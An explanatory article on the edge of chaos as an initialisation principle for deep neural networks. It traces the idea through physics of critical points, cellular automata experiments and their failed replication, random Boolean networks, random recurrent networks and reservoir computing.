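# Criticality and the edge of chaos as a design principle for deep neural networks

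## Order, chaos and critical points, and what they mean for a neural network

In the theory of deep learning, the edge of chaos is the boundary between two ways an untrained neural network can transform its inputs. On one side, different inputs become more alike as they pass through the network, and on the other, nearly identical inputs drift apart. According to a design principle with roots in statistical physics, a deep network should begin training on this boundary. The phrase "edge of chaos" dates from research on complex systems in the late 1980s, but much of the related vocabulary is older and comes from the study of magnets and fluids.

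### A chain of multiplications

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. In the simplest deep version, which Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, set out for physicists, the units (neurons) sit in layers. Each neuron takes the outputs of the previous layer, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation function. In symbols, layer l computes

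h^l = W^l x^(l−1) + b^l, and then x^l = φ(h^l),

where x^(l−1) is the list of outputs from the layer before, W^l the matrix of weights and b^l the list of biases. A common choice for φ is tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. Another is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The number of neurons in a layer is the width N, and the number of layers is the depth L.

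Practitioners usually initialise a network by drawing its weights and biases at random. A common choice is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N for each weight and σ_b² for each bias. Dividing by N keeps the size of a sum over N neurons the same regardless of layer width. The weight variance σ_w² and the bias variance σ_b² therefore describe the starting state of a network of any width, and the edge of chaos is a condition on their values.

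Training then adjusts the weights and biases to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. The gradient lists the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight and bias, and each training step uses it to move these parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, starts from the error at the output and works back towards the first layer, multiplying at each layer by that layer's weights and by the slope of φ.

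In a deep network, each layer multiplies the small difference between two inputs again. For a toy network with a single neuron per layer, we can assume, as *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) does, that every weight has the same value w. If the slope of φ is s, each layer multiplies the difference by ws. After a hundred layers, ws = 0.9 leaves about 0.00003 of the difference, while ws = 1.1 magnifies it about 14,000 times. Only a factor of 1 preserves it. Over the same hundred layers, even 0.99 leaves just 37% of the difference, and 1.01 multiplies it by 2.7. To keep the change within that range, a network of a thousand layers would need a factor within 0.1% of 1.

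Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same factors in reverse order. With a factor of 0.9, the error signal that reaches the first layer is about 0.00003 times its size at the output, so the early layers hardly change while the late ones train. This is the vanishing gradient problem. With a factor of 1.1, the gradients explode, and a step size that suits the last layer is thousands of times too large for the first. Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, calls vanishing and exploding gradients a fundamental obstacle to training deep networks by gradient methods.

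A real layer multiplies by a matrix, which can stretch a difference in one direction and shrink it in another. The object to study is then the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input, which is a product with one factor per layer. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues, 2025) ties exploding and vanishing gradients to the spectrum of this matrix, roughly the set of factors by which it stretches different directions. The forward and backward problems still match when the layers are matrices. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) reports that in random networks with bell-curve weights, the squared size of a gradient that starts in a random direction at the output has exactly the same distribution as the squared distance between two nearby inputs after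 they pass through the network.

*Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022) explains why a theory would focus on untrained networks. Gradients often, though not always, fluctuate most at the start of training, so the problem of fluctuating gradients is mainly one of random networks.

### What physicists mean by a critical point

A magnet illustrates most of the terms physicists use for systems whose behaviour changes character when a parameter crosses a threshold. Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a small magnet. Neighbouring atoms tend to line up, but heat knocks them out of line. Above a critical temperature, about 770 °C for iron, the heat dominates, the atoms point in all directions and the piece has no magnetisation. Below it, the atoms favour a common direction, weakly at first and more strongly as the iron cools. The two regimes are called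 phases, and the change from one to the other is a phase transition. Temperature, which the experimenter sets, is the control parameter. Magnetisation, which is zero in one phase and non-zero in the other, is the order parameter.

The magnetisation grows from zero without a jump, so the transition is continuous and its threshold is a critical point. Many transitions have no critical point. When water boils at ordinary pressure, for example, its density jumps from that of a liquid to that of a vapour.

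Several quantities grow without limit as a system approaches its critical point. One is the correlation length, the distance over which fluctuations in different parts of the system are linked. Muñoz (2017), in *Colloquium*, a review of criticality in living systems, explains that it must span the whole system at the critical point because a magnet can develop a common direction only if the whole piece coordinates. The effect is visible in carbon dioxide, which turns cloudy at its liquid–gas critical point because density fluctuations of every size scatter light. The susceptibility, the response of the order parameter to a small outside push such as a weak magnetic field, also diverges. So does the time the system needs to settle after a disturbance, an effect called critical slowing down.

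Near the critical point these quantities follow power laws. Just below the critical temperature T_c, the magnetisation is proportional to (T_c − T)^β, where β is a critical exponent. Critical exponents depend on few details of the system. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* lists measured values of β of 0.324 for a liquid turning into vapour and 0.327 for a mixture of two fluids, although another liquid–vapour experiment gave 0.341. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (2024) notes that the same model describes the critical points of water and of uniaxial magnets, whose atoms line up along a single axis. Systems that differ in detail but share their exponents form a universality class.

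Universality is much of what draws people outside physics to critical points. If small-scale details stop mattering near a critical point, a crude model of a brain or a neural network may still get the large-scale behaviour right, and Muñoz makes this argument for biology. But the location of the critical point does depend on those details. Iron and nickel lose their magnetism at different temperatures, and the edge of chaos has to be calculated separately for each activation function.

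A model closer to neural networks than any magnet is the contact process, which Muñoz uses as a worked example. Each node of a network is either active or quiet. Active nodes fall quiet at rate 1 and activate quiet neighbours at rate λ. If every node connects to every other and the nodes are very numerous, the active fraction ρ obeys

dρ/dt = (λ − 1)ρ − λρ².

For λ below 1, the activity decays exponentially over a time of about 1/(1 − λ). For λ above 1, it settles at 1 − 1/λ. At λ = 1, the linear term disappears and the activity decays as 1/t, which is slower than any exponential. The equation tracks the average activity and ignores the fluctuations of individual nodes, a simplification called mean-field theory. The theory of deep networks uses the same simplification, which is exact for infinitely wide layers.

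The resemblance extends beyond the method, because Caesar gives a rule of the same form for two inputs passing through a random network with a smooth activation function, with depth in place of time and the dissimilarity of the inputs in place of ρ. The dissimilarity shrinks exponentially with depth in the ordered phase, but on the edge of chaos it eventually falls as one over the number of layers. The usual summary, that the edge preserves differences at any depth, is therefore strictly true only of very small differences.

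The physics terms carry over fairly directly. The weight and bias variances are the control parameters. The distance between two inputs, once it settles after many layers, can serve as the order parameter, though it is zero in the ordered phase and positive in the chaotic one, the reverse of the magnet. The correlation length corresponds to the number of layers over which a difference shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7). In the toy chain, this is about 9.5 layers when each layer multiplies the difference by 0.9, about 100 layers at 0.99, and infinite at 1.

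It is less settled how much of the rest of the theory of critical points carries over to neural networks. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) assigns signal propagation in deep networks to the universality class of directed percolation, which also includes the contact process. But this kind of criticality concerns the strength of a single signal, whereas the edge of chaos concerns the similarity of two signals. In the paper's analysis, the two critical points coincide only at a weight variance of 1 and a bias variance of 0. In addition, true divergences occur only in infinite systems, so a finite system shows a rounded peak where the theory has a spike.

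### Chaos and the Lyapunov exponent

Unlike the disorder in a magnet, which comes from heat, chaos needs no randomness. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, yet tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially until long-range prediction fails. The Lyapunov exponent measures the rate at which such differences grow or shrink. If a small difference δ₀ becomes δ_n after n steps, the exponent is the value that (1/n) ln(δ_n/δ₀) approaches as n grows, which is the average logarithm of the factor that multiplies the difference at each step. Neighbouring states converge when the exponent is negative and separate when it is positive. For the toy chain, the exponent is −0.105 at a factor of 0.9, zero at 1, and +0.095 at 1.1.

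The logarithm matters whenever the factors vary. In an example of Caesar's, each layer multiplies the squared distance between two inputs by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The average over many such networks stays the same. But 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99, so in most networks the squared distance shrinks by 1% every two layers, or about 40% over a hundred, while a few networks with unusually many factors of 1.1 keep the average from falling. The Lyapunov exponent, which is negative here, describes the network that a practitioner is likely to get.

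Chaos requires both a positive exponent and states that stay within bounds. The bounds force growing differences to fold back on themselves. If φ were a straight line, the toy chain with a factor of 1.1 would amplify every difference without limit, but it would not be chaotic because its states would be unbounded. The flat ends of tanh keep the states bounded, and Gabrié and colleagues describe the chaotic phase of random networks as amplification followed by folding. Gradients explode in the chaotic phase and vanish in the ordered phase.

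The exponent is defined over infinitely many steps of one fixed rule, while a deep network has a finite number of layers, each with its own random weights. It can still be applied loosely to the network because the layers are statistically alike and there are many of them.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who invoke the edge of chaos may be making any of three claims. The most modest is that a system crosses a boundary from order to chaos at some identifiable value of a parameter. A bolder claim is that the system performs best at that boundary. The boldest is that systems move to the boundary by themselves, through evolution, learning or some other feedback.

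None of these follows from the one before. An iron magnet has a critical point at 770 °C, but it does not perform any task better at that temperature, and it does not reach it on its own. Some systems do tune themselves to a critical point without performing any task. In the sandpile model, which Muñoz reviews, grains arrive slowly and topple quickly once a slope is too steep, and this feedback keeps the pile at its critical point with no outside adjustment.

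The distinction goes back to an early dispute over cellular automata, the simple grid-based programs in which researchers first looked for an edge of chaos. Christopher Langton claimed that these programs undergo a transition from order to chaos. In *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber separate this claim from two hypotheses that Norman Packard set out to test: that the programs capable of complex computation lie near the transition, and that evolution tends to select programs there. A companion paper, *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, also treats computation and evolution as separate questions. Mitchell and colleagues objected that nobody had formulated the hypotheses rigorously, and that "edge of chaos" still needed a proper definition.

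That objection is weaker for deep networks. Mean-field theory gives a formula for the boundary, so there is little dispute that it exists, at least at infinite width. "Performs best" is still ambiguous. It can mean that a network trains at all, that it trains quickly, or that it makes few errors on unseen data, and a network could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The design principle depends on some version of this performance claim, but it does not require networks to find the edge unaided, because the designer puts them there. Whether training moves networks towards the edge is a separate question, and answering it requires starting them elsewhere and tracking where they go.

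The rival views differ mostly over performance. The oldest is that computation in general is richest near a phase transition, and its evidence comes from cellular automata, Boolean networks and random recurrent networks, in which the same layer is applied repeatedly to its own output. The central view in the subject is narrower. It is that a deep network should start at the edge of chaos because gradients and differences between inputs survive there.

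Others agree on the problem but want a stronger condition than the edge of chaos. *Activation function design for deep networks* (2021) argues that the edge prevents vanishing and exploding gradients only on average, so supporters of dynamical isometry want the Jacobian to neither stretch nor shrink any direction. A more practical approach is to use architectural features, such as shortcuts around layers or steps that rescale the signals, to make careful tuning unnecessary. Hanin lists special architectures, precise initialisation and well-chosen activation functions as approaches to the same problem, which suggests that they may partly substitute for one another.

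Some critics hold that the edge of chaos is the wrong target, since the initialisation that lets the deepest networks train may not give the lowest error on new data. By contrast, *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025) extends the idea of criticality well beyond initialisation and links good function in deep networks to a critical state with balanced activity and a Lyapunov exponent near zero. Researchers test this claim partly by looking for avalanches, which are bursts of activity set off by a small disturbance.

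## The view that computation is best near a phase transition: cellular automata and Boolean networks

The oldest performance claim concerns cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update at once in discrete time steps. Each cell is in one of a few states, and its next state depends only on its own current state and those of its near neighbours. Every cell follows the same rule table, which gives the next state for each combination. With two states, 0 and 1, and one neighbour on each side, there are eight combinations and therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible tables. For example, one table makes every cell adopt the majority state among itself and its two neighbours, and another leaves every cell unchanged.

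Even small rule tables can produce elaborate patterns. In the 1980s Stephen Wolfram sorted automata into four classes by their behaviour. Class I automata settle into a uniform state, and Class II automata freeze or repeat a short cycle. Class III automata produce patterns that look random indefinitely. Class IV automata produce complex localised structures, some of them long-lived. In John Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, structures called gliders travel across the grid and can act as signals. With a suitable starting pattern, the grid works as a general-purpose computer.

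### Langton's case for the middle of the range

Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, asked which rule tables can support computation at all. He ordered them by a single number, λ (unrelated to the rate λ in the contact process). One state counts as the resting state. If a table has T entries and n of them lead to the resting state, then

λ = (T − n)/T.

At λ = 0, all activity stops after one step. With k states, the table is most mixed at λ = 1 − 1/k, where every state appears equally often among the outcomes.

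The argument for an intermediate λ starts from the premise that a computer must store information, transmit it, and let stored and transmitted information change each other. Signals die out before they travel far in a strongly ordered automaton, while in a strongly disordered one they spread but are soon lost in noise because all other disturbances spread too. A universal computer, one that can run any program, must also keep information for any length of time and send it any distance. This requires correlations of unlimited range, like those physicists find at a critical point.

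To look for such a point, Langton took one-dimensional automata with four states and two neighbours on each side, whose rule tables have 4⁵ = 1,024 entries. He began with a table that sent everything to the resting state, replaced a few entries at a time, and ran each version on a ring of 128 cells. At λ = 0.20 the activity settled into a repeating pattern within about 10 steps, and at 0.40 it took about 60. At 0.45 it took almost 1,000, and moving structures appeared that collided with stationary ones. At 0.50 the typical time was about 12,000 steps and grew roughly exponentially with the size of the ring. Beyond that the automata were effectively chaotic, and the time they took to reach their typical chaotic behaviour fell to about 10 steps at 0.65 and a single step at 0.75. The peak in these times near λ = 0.50 is the critical slowing down of a phase transition.

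In a larger survey of about 10,000 runs of two-dimensional automata with eight states, Langton measured the mutual information between a cell's state and its state one step later, which is how much the first helps predict the second. It was highest when the disorder of individual cells was about a third of its maximum, and it fell off on either side. He interpreted the peak as a compromise in which cells are correlated enough to communicate but not so strongly that they merely copy one another.

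In the survey, different sequences of tables became chaotic at different values of λ, and many jumped directly from fairly ordered to fairly disordered behaviour. These jumps resemble boiling water more than a magnet at its critical temperature, but the argument about unlimited correlations requires a continuous transition like the magnet's. Langton called his overall interpretation "only a conjecture at this point". He had shown that signals and long-lived patterns occur near a transition, but he had not tested the automata on any task.

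### Packard's evolution experiment and the onset of chaos

*Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* describes a 1988 experiment in which Norman Packard used a genetic algorithm to evolve cellular automata rules for a specific task. The algorithm keeps the best rules in a population and replaces the worst with mutated recombinations of the survivors. Each cell had two possible states and three neighbours on each side. The automata had to decide whether the starting row contained more 1s than 0s, and answer by turning every cell to the majority state.

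This is hard because each cell's update depends on at most seven cells of a long row, so a good rule has to carry information across the whole row. The eight-entry majority table from the start of this section fails at the task. Two adjacent cells in the same state always form a majority in each other's neighbourhoods, so neither changes, and the row freezes into blocks instead of settling into a single state.

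Packard located the transitions by measuring how fast a difference between two copies of an automaton spreads. Averaged over many rules, the speed rose from zero around λ = 0.25 and fell back around 0.80. There are two transitions because swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns λ into 1 − λ. He then evolved a set of rules that started evenly spread over λ, and after 100 generations they had clustered near the two transitions. Mitchell and colleagues estimated that about 66% of them fell between 0.13 and 0.33 or between 0.73 and 0.93, compared with 40% for an even spread. According to Langton, Packard's explanation was that evolution can more easily exploit a general capacity for computation than find a rule hard-wired for one job.

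James Crutchfield and Karl Young reached a related result by studying the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), an equation whose output goes from steady to periodic to chaotic as r increases. They turned the output into strings of symbols and asked how large a machine one would need to recognise those strings. Periodic strings need little memory, and so do purely random ones, which have no pattern to remember. Strings between these extremes need larger machines, and Mitchell and colleagues report that at the onset of chaos the machine has to be of a more powerful kind. This is good evidence that behaviour is most richly structured at that transition. However, it concerns only the complexity of a system's output, since the logistic map is not solving a problem.

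### The failed replication

In 1993, Melanie Mitchell, Peter Hraber and Crutchfield tried to repeat Packard's experiment. They kept his task and his type of automaton, whose rule tables have 2⁷ = 128 entries, and used a ring of 149 cells. Each run began with 100 random rules spread evenly over λ. In every generation they tested each rule on 300 starting rows and scored it by the fraction of cells that ended in the correct state. They carried the best 50 rules over unchanged and made 50 new ones by recombining and mutating rules from the previous generation. They did 30 runs of 100 generations each.

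Mitchell and colleagues' rules gathered in two peaks at about λ = 0.43 and 0.57, much closer to the middle of the range than Packard's. Of the 3,000 rules in their final populations, 5 fell in the bands that had held two-thirds of Packard's rules.

They had theoretical grounds to expect this, since the task is symmetric in 0 and 1. A rule with λ well below one half sends most combinations to 0, so it will reduce the number of 1s in some rows where 1s are the majority, and this may lead to the wrong answer. The further λ is from one half, the more such rows there are. The best rule they tested, which Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin had designed by hand for another purpose, has λ of exactly one half and scored about 0.98, while no evolved rule scored above 0.95.

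Chance also pushes λ toward one half, because far more tables have λ near one half than near 0.25, just as a long series of coin flips rarely gives three times as many tails as heads. When the team switched selection off and left only mutation and recombination, the population had largely drifted to the middle by generation 10. The small dip at one half comes from the strategies that evolution found. Some rules filled the ring with 1s if it contained a large enough block of 1s, and otherwise with 0s. A λ slightly below one half makes such a rule less likely to create a false block by accident. Other rules did the reverse and had λ slightly above one half.

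It is still unclear why Packard's rules ended up elsewhere. His algorithm penalised rules too similar to existing ones, but *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* reports that adding a comparable penalty changed little. Mitchell and colleagues suspected two other, unpublished features of his algorithm. He regularly injected new random rules at various values of λ, and he used a much higher mutation rate. Either could have kept the population from converging. He also did not report how well the rules in his two peaks performed, so there is no evidence that they were good at the task.

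### What can be said in reply

The replication is more damaging to λ than to the edge of chaos. The hand-designed rule's λ is at the centre of the range in which the average automaton is chaotic, yet the rule is not chaotic, since it sends nearly every row to all 0s or all 1s. Two of the 256 smallest tables also show how little λ tells us about an individual rule. Both have λ = 1/2, but one leaves every cell unchanged, while the other, rule 150 in Wolfram's numbering, is chaotic. Rule 150 sets a cell to 1 when an odd number of the three cells made up of it and its two neighbours are 1.

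Langton had anticipated part of this, warning that λ separates the regimes poorly when rule tables are small. He worked with tables of at least 1,024 entries, while those in the evolution experiments had 128. If 128 entries are too few, the replication does not count against his hypothesis, but Packard's experiment no longer supports it.

A defender can also make the weaker claim that capable rules are more common near the transition. Mitchell and colleagues accept that their results do not rule this out. They claim to have refuted only the strict version, that any rule that performs a complex computation must lie near a critical λ. They also object that any single task favours its own range of λ, so no single task can test a general law.

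A deeper disagreement concerns what should count as computation. Langton was mostly interested in universal computation, which may require a carefully prepared starting pattern. *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* questions whether this capacity matters much for nature or engineering, because few natural systems will ever encounter such a pattern and programming an automaton this way for a practical task would be extremely inefficient. It also cites work by James Hanson and Crutchfield, who filtered out the random-looking background of some apparently chaotic automata and found particle-like structures underneath. A system that looks disordered may therefore still be computing if its apparent chaos hides organised signals.

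### Language models trained on automata

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) returned to the idea in a different form in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*. They trained copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to predict the behaviour of cellular automata. They trained each copy on data from only one of the two-state, three-cell rules, in windows of 100 cells and 60 time steps. They then froze the model's internal layers, trained new input and output layers, and tested how well the frozen layers worked for other tasks: an easy and a hard puzzle with coloured shapes, predicting moves in strong players' chess games, and the game of Nim.

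Models that had seen more complex data generally did better. Complexity here means how poorly the automaton's output compresses. Performance means accuracy for chess, and how quickly the model reached a fixed accuracy for the other tasks. The correlation between the two was 0.73 on the easy puzzle, 0.39 on the hard one, 0.44 on chess and 0.63 on Nim. On the hard puzzle and chess, complexity therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in performance between rules.

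A rising correlation supports the claim that more complexity is better, which is different from the claim that the edge of chaos is best. For the second claim, Zhang and colleagues' evidence is that models trained on some chaotic rules, including 105, 146 and 150, did worse on the hard puzzle and chess, while models trained on Class IV rules did especially well on chess. On the two puzzles, chaotic rules as a group still beat the uniform and periodic ones. The evidence for a peak is therefore weaker than the evidence for the upward trend. The order of events in the data did matter, since models learned the easy puzzle much more slowly when the researchers shuffled the time steps.

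The paper also cites the 1993 replication as evidence that rules near the edge of chaos are more capable of complex tasks, but the replication concluded the opposite about Packard's result.

Even if the peak is real, it is a result about training data. The order or chaos is in the automaton that generated the examples. The experiment did not vary the spread of GPT-2's initial weights or measure whether its layers stretch or shrink small differences, and a network could learn from Class IV data while far from its own edge of chaos. The finding is relevant to choosing synthetic data, a line of work that *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) continues, but it gives no guidance on how to initialise a deep network.

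### Boolean networks, where the boundary can be calculated

Random Boolean networks, a model from biology, are a closer ancestor of the deep-network theory than cellular automata are. Stuart Kauffman proposed them in 1969, treating genes as switches that are either on or off. Each of the N nodes receives inputs from K nodes chosen at random, and a randomly chosen table maps those inputs to the node's next state. Unlike in a cellular automaton, the inputs can come from anywhere in the network and each node has its own table. Kauffman's paper, *Metabolic stability and epigenesis in randomly constructed genetic nets*, reported that networks with two or three inputs per gene behave with great order and stability.

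Seventeen years later, Derrida and Pomeau (1986), in *Random Networks of Automata*, worked out where the order ends. Take two copies of a network that differ in a fraction y of their nodes. If all K inputs of a node agree between the copies, which has probability (1 − y)^K, its next state agrees too. If at least one input differs, the two copies read different entries of the node's table. Suppose each entry is 1 with probability p, the bias, independently of the others. Two entries then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), because either can be the 1. The fraction of differing nodes after one step is therefore

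y′ = 2p(1 − p) [1 − (1 − y)^K].

When y is small, 1 − (1 − y)^K is approximately Ky, so each step multiplies the difference by 2p(1 − p)K. Equivalently, a changed node feeds K others on average and flips each with probability 2p(1 − p). The network is ordered if this product is below 1 and chaotic if it is above 1. With unbiased tables (p = 1/2), the product is K/2, so the critical number of inputs is 2. The table below gives the formula's results for a very large unbiased network in which 0.1% of the nodes initially differ.

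| Inputs K | Multiplier for small differences | Differing nodes after 10 steps | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0995% | 0, very slowly |
| 4 | 2 | 36% | 46% |

At K = 2 the formula reduces to y′ = y − y²/2, and the difference takes about 2,000 steps to halve. At K = 4 the difference nearly doubles at each step until it is too large for the small-difference rule to apply. Bias reduces this growth, and with four inputs the multiplier falls to 1 when about 85% of the table entries are the same. Without bias, the multiplier at K = 3 is 1.5, so this case is chaotic, although it is one of the two that Kauffman had grouped together as orderly.

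The derivation treats the inputs as independent of the network's past, which would be true if all the connections and tables were redrawn at every step, but in Kauffman's networks they stay fixed. Derrida and Pomeau called their version an annealed approximation. They tested it against existing simulations of fixed networks of 108 nodes, using the distance between the states at steps 24 and 25. For K = 3, the formula predicts an eventual distance of 0.382, and the simulations gave 0.37. For K = 5, the prediction was 0.481 and the simulations gave 0.485. For K = 2, the prediction was 0 and the simulations gave 0.113, with an uncertainty of 0.097. Slow decay explains much of that gap, because under the formula two random states would still differ in about 7% of nodes after 24 steps.

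Later work gave the shortcut stronger support. *Numerical and Theoretical Studies of Noise Effects in the Kauffman Model* notes that, in the limit of infinitely many nodes, the overlap between two states evolves in exactly the same way in fixed and redrawn networks. *Supercriticality of Annealed Approximations of Boolean Networks* (2010) describes a proof by Chatterjee and Durrett that the same critical curve holds when the connections stay fixed and only the tables change.

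Kauffman's argument that the boundary is useful has held up less well than the evidence that it exists. He equated each cell type with one of the repeating patterns into which a network settles. In simulations of critical networks, the number of patterns grew as the square root of the number of genes, which apparently matched the biological data of the time. Drossel (2007), in *Random Boolean Networks*, explains that both the biological data and the simulation result were wrong. Genome sequencing corrected the gene counts, and larger simulations and exact calculations showed that the number of patterns grows faster than any power of the network's size. An article in Physics Today still describes critical dynamics as a rough but reasonable explanation of why cells are robust, but notes that the biological networks studied in detail do not look randomly assembled.

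The annealed approximation fits deep networks better than it fit gene networks. Each layer of a deep network has its own random weights at initialization, so the connections really are redrawn at each step, as Derrida and Pomeau had to assume. Kauffman's original networks reuse the same connections at every step, so they correspond to recurrent neural networks.

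## Chaos in random recurrent networks, and the case from reservoir computing

A recurrent network's output becomes its next input, so a disturbance can affect its activity long afterward. In 1988, three physicists worked out when a large random network of this kind becomes chaotic. Later researchers gave similar networks tasks, which made it possible to test whether performance peaks at the boundary between order and chaos.

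### A solvable model of chaos

*Chaos in random neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers, 1988) solved a model that came out of the physics of spin glasses. These are magnets in which some randomly chosen pairs of atoms tend to point in the same direction and others in opposite directions. The two atoms in a pair affect each other in the same way. A neural network with couplings that are symmetric in this sense has an energy that can only fall, so its activity eventually comes to rest. But neuron A may excite neuron B while B inhibits A. Without that symmetry there is no such energy, and the activity can cycle or wander indefinitely.

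In the model, the activity x_i of each of N neurons follows

dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j J_ij tanh(x_j).

The first term makes the activity decay over about one unit of time, and the sum is the input from the other neurons. The couplings J_ij are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance g²/N. The only free parameter is the gain g, and g² corresponds to the weight variance σ_w² of a deep network.

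Because tanh(0) = 0, a silent network stays silent. To test whether silence is stable, we can replace tanh(x) by x, which is accurate when all activities are small. The coupling matrix multiplies each of its eigenvectors, which are patterns of activity, by a number called the eigenvalue. A pattern with eigenvalue μ grows at a rate of Re(μ) − 1, or shrinks if this is negative. In a large network the eigenvalues spread evenly over a disc of radius g in the complex plane, so the highest rate is g − 1. At g = 0.9, every small disturbance eventually dies out, and the slowest pattern takes 10 time units to shrink by a factor of e. At g = 1.1, about 1.6% of the patterns grow.

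This calculation fails once the activity is large enough for tanh to flatten. *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks* (Crisanti and Sompolinsky, 2018) gives the full derivation of what happens then, building on an unpublished manuscript from 1988. Each neuron's input is a sum of many small random contributions, so it behaves like noise with a bell-curve distribution. This noise comes from other neurons that are statistically identical to the one receiving it, so its correlations over time must match those of the neuron's own output. Dynamical mean-field theory, the time-dependent version of mean-field theory, is a method for finding correlations that satisfy this condition.

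Let Δ(τ) be the average product of a neuron's activity at two moments τ apart. The condition reduces to

d²Δ/dτ² = −∂V/∂Δ,

which is Newton's equation for a ball at position Δ rolling over a landscape V, with τ in the role of time. The shape of V depends on g and on the ball's starting point, Δ(0). Physicists still use this picture, for example in *Predictable Mean-Field Chaos in Random Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026).

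For g below 1, the only solution is Δ = 0, so the network falls silent. For g above 1, there are several solutions. A ball at rest in a valley corresponds to activity frozen at non-zero values, and a ball rolling back and forth corresponds to a regular rhythm. The ball can also start level with the hilltop at Δ = 0, roll through the valley and approach the top without ever reaching it. This corresponds to activity that never settles or repeats, and whose correlation with its own past fades to zero. Crisanti and Sompolinsky compared two copies of the same network and showed that only this last solution is stable. Its Lyapunov exponent is positive, so the network is chaotic.

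With tanh as the activation function, chaos sets in gradually. The Lyapunov exponent is g − 1 below the transition but only about (g − 1)²/2 just above it. At g = 1.1, two nearby states take about 200 time units to separate by a factor of e, while the activity loses its correlation with its own past over about 17 time units. Both times grow without limit as g falls towards 1, which is the critical slowing down of a continuous transition. However, *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (2024) reports that chaos appears abruptly in the same model with some other activation functions.

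### Why a reservoir needs both memory and separation

*Statistical field theory for neural networks* (2019) states as a known fact that information processing is best close to the onset of chaos, though the results above don't establish this. Important evidence for the claim comes from reservoir computing, which Herbert Jaeger and a group around Wolfgang Maass introduced independently in the early 2000s. An input signal drives a fixed random recurrent network, the reservoir. A readout takes a weighted sum of the neurons' current activities, and training adjusts only these weights, often by ordinary linear regression.

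Reservoirs are useful for studying the edge of chaos because their recurrent weights are not trained. Packard evolved his cellular automata for one task, whereas a reservoir's dynamics, ordered or chaotic, depend only on its random weights and its input. But reservoirs are an imperfect guide to deep networks, in which training changes all the weights.

The readout uses only the reservoir's present state, so that state has to carry information about the past. Suppose two copies of a reservoir start in different states and then receive the same input. If their states converge, the reservoir has what Jaeger called the echo state property, meaning that after a while its state depends on its recent inputs and not on where it started. Legenstein and Maass (2005), in *What makes a dynamical system computationally powerful?*, treat this as essentially the same requirement as being in the ordered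 phase. In a chaotic reservoir the copies stay apart, so the same input can lead to many different states, and a fixed readout is unlikely to map all of them to the same answer.

A reservoir also needs separation, meaning that different past inputs must leave it in different states. Deep in the ordered phase, the trace of an old input disappears within a few steps. Chaotic reservoirs separate inputs very well, but two copies of the same reservoir that receive the same input also diverge if they start in different states. The argument for the edge is that a reservoir just on the ordered side of it keeps traces of its inputs for a long time and still has the echo state property.

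### Bertschinger and Natschläger's test

Bertschinger and Natschläger (2004), in *Real-Time Computation at the Edge of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this argument with reservoirs of 250 threshold units. Each unit adds up the outputs of four randomly chosen units, multiplied by random weights with mean zero and variance σ², and adds an external input that all units share. It then outputs the sign of the total, +1 or −1. At each step the input is randomly either ū + 1 or ū − 1, where ū is a constant offset.

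They located the boundary by adapting Derrida and Pomeau's annealed approximation. With four inputs per unit, this approximation places the boundary where changing a single input flips a unit's output with probability 1/4.

The external input strongly affects where this happens. Without it, changing one of the four signals that reach a unit flips the unit's output with probability 1/3. Each step then multiplies a small difference by 4/3, and the network is chaotic however small its weights are, because a threshold unit responds only to the sign of its total input. A strong external input creates the ordered phase by keeping most of these totals well away from zero. Only the size of the weights relative to the external input matters, so doubling that input, including its offset, quadruples the weight variance at the edge of chaos.

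Bertschinger and Natschläger also calculated how far apart different input sequences drive the network's state, and subtracted the distance that different starting states alone would produce. The difference peaks at the boundary between the ordered and chaotic phases. It is small deep in the ordered phase, where both distances are small, and also small in the chaotic phase, where both are large.

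In the performance test, the readout had to compute whether the number of high inputs among three consecutive past steps was odd. This task, called delayed parity, requires the reservoir to remember inputs and combine them nonlinearly, since no weighted sum of the three inputs separates the odd cases from the even ones. Performance was measured by memory capacity, the mutual information between the readout's output and the correct answer, summed over all delays. Memory capacity was highest near the boundary, and Bertschinger and Natschläger concluded that such networks can perform complex computations on time series only there. But performance also fell as the offset ū increased, so distance from the boundary was evidently not the only factor. Legenstein and Maass remark that the reason for this drop is unclear.

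Natschläger, Bertschinger and Legenstein, in *At the Edge of Chaos*, extended the test beyond a single task, using networks of 500 units, each with five or ten inputs. Performance on parity again peaked near the critical line, as did the average score on 50 randomly chosen functions of the five most recent inputs to the network. They also designed a rule by which each unit adjusts its own weights to bring the network to this line. A unit whose total is far from the threshold is unlikely to flip, so each unit estimates its flip probability from that distance. It shrinks its weights slightly if the estimate is above 1/K, where K is its number of inputs, and enlarges them if it is below. Networks that started deep in either phase moved to the boundary under this rule, and they did as well on parity as networks that the researchers had placed there.

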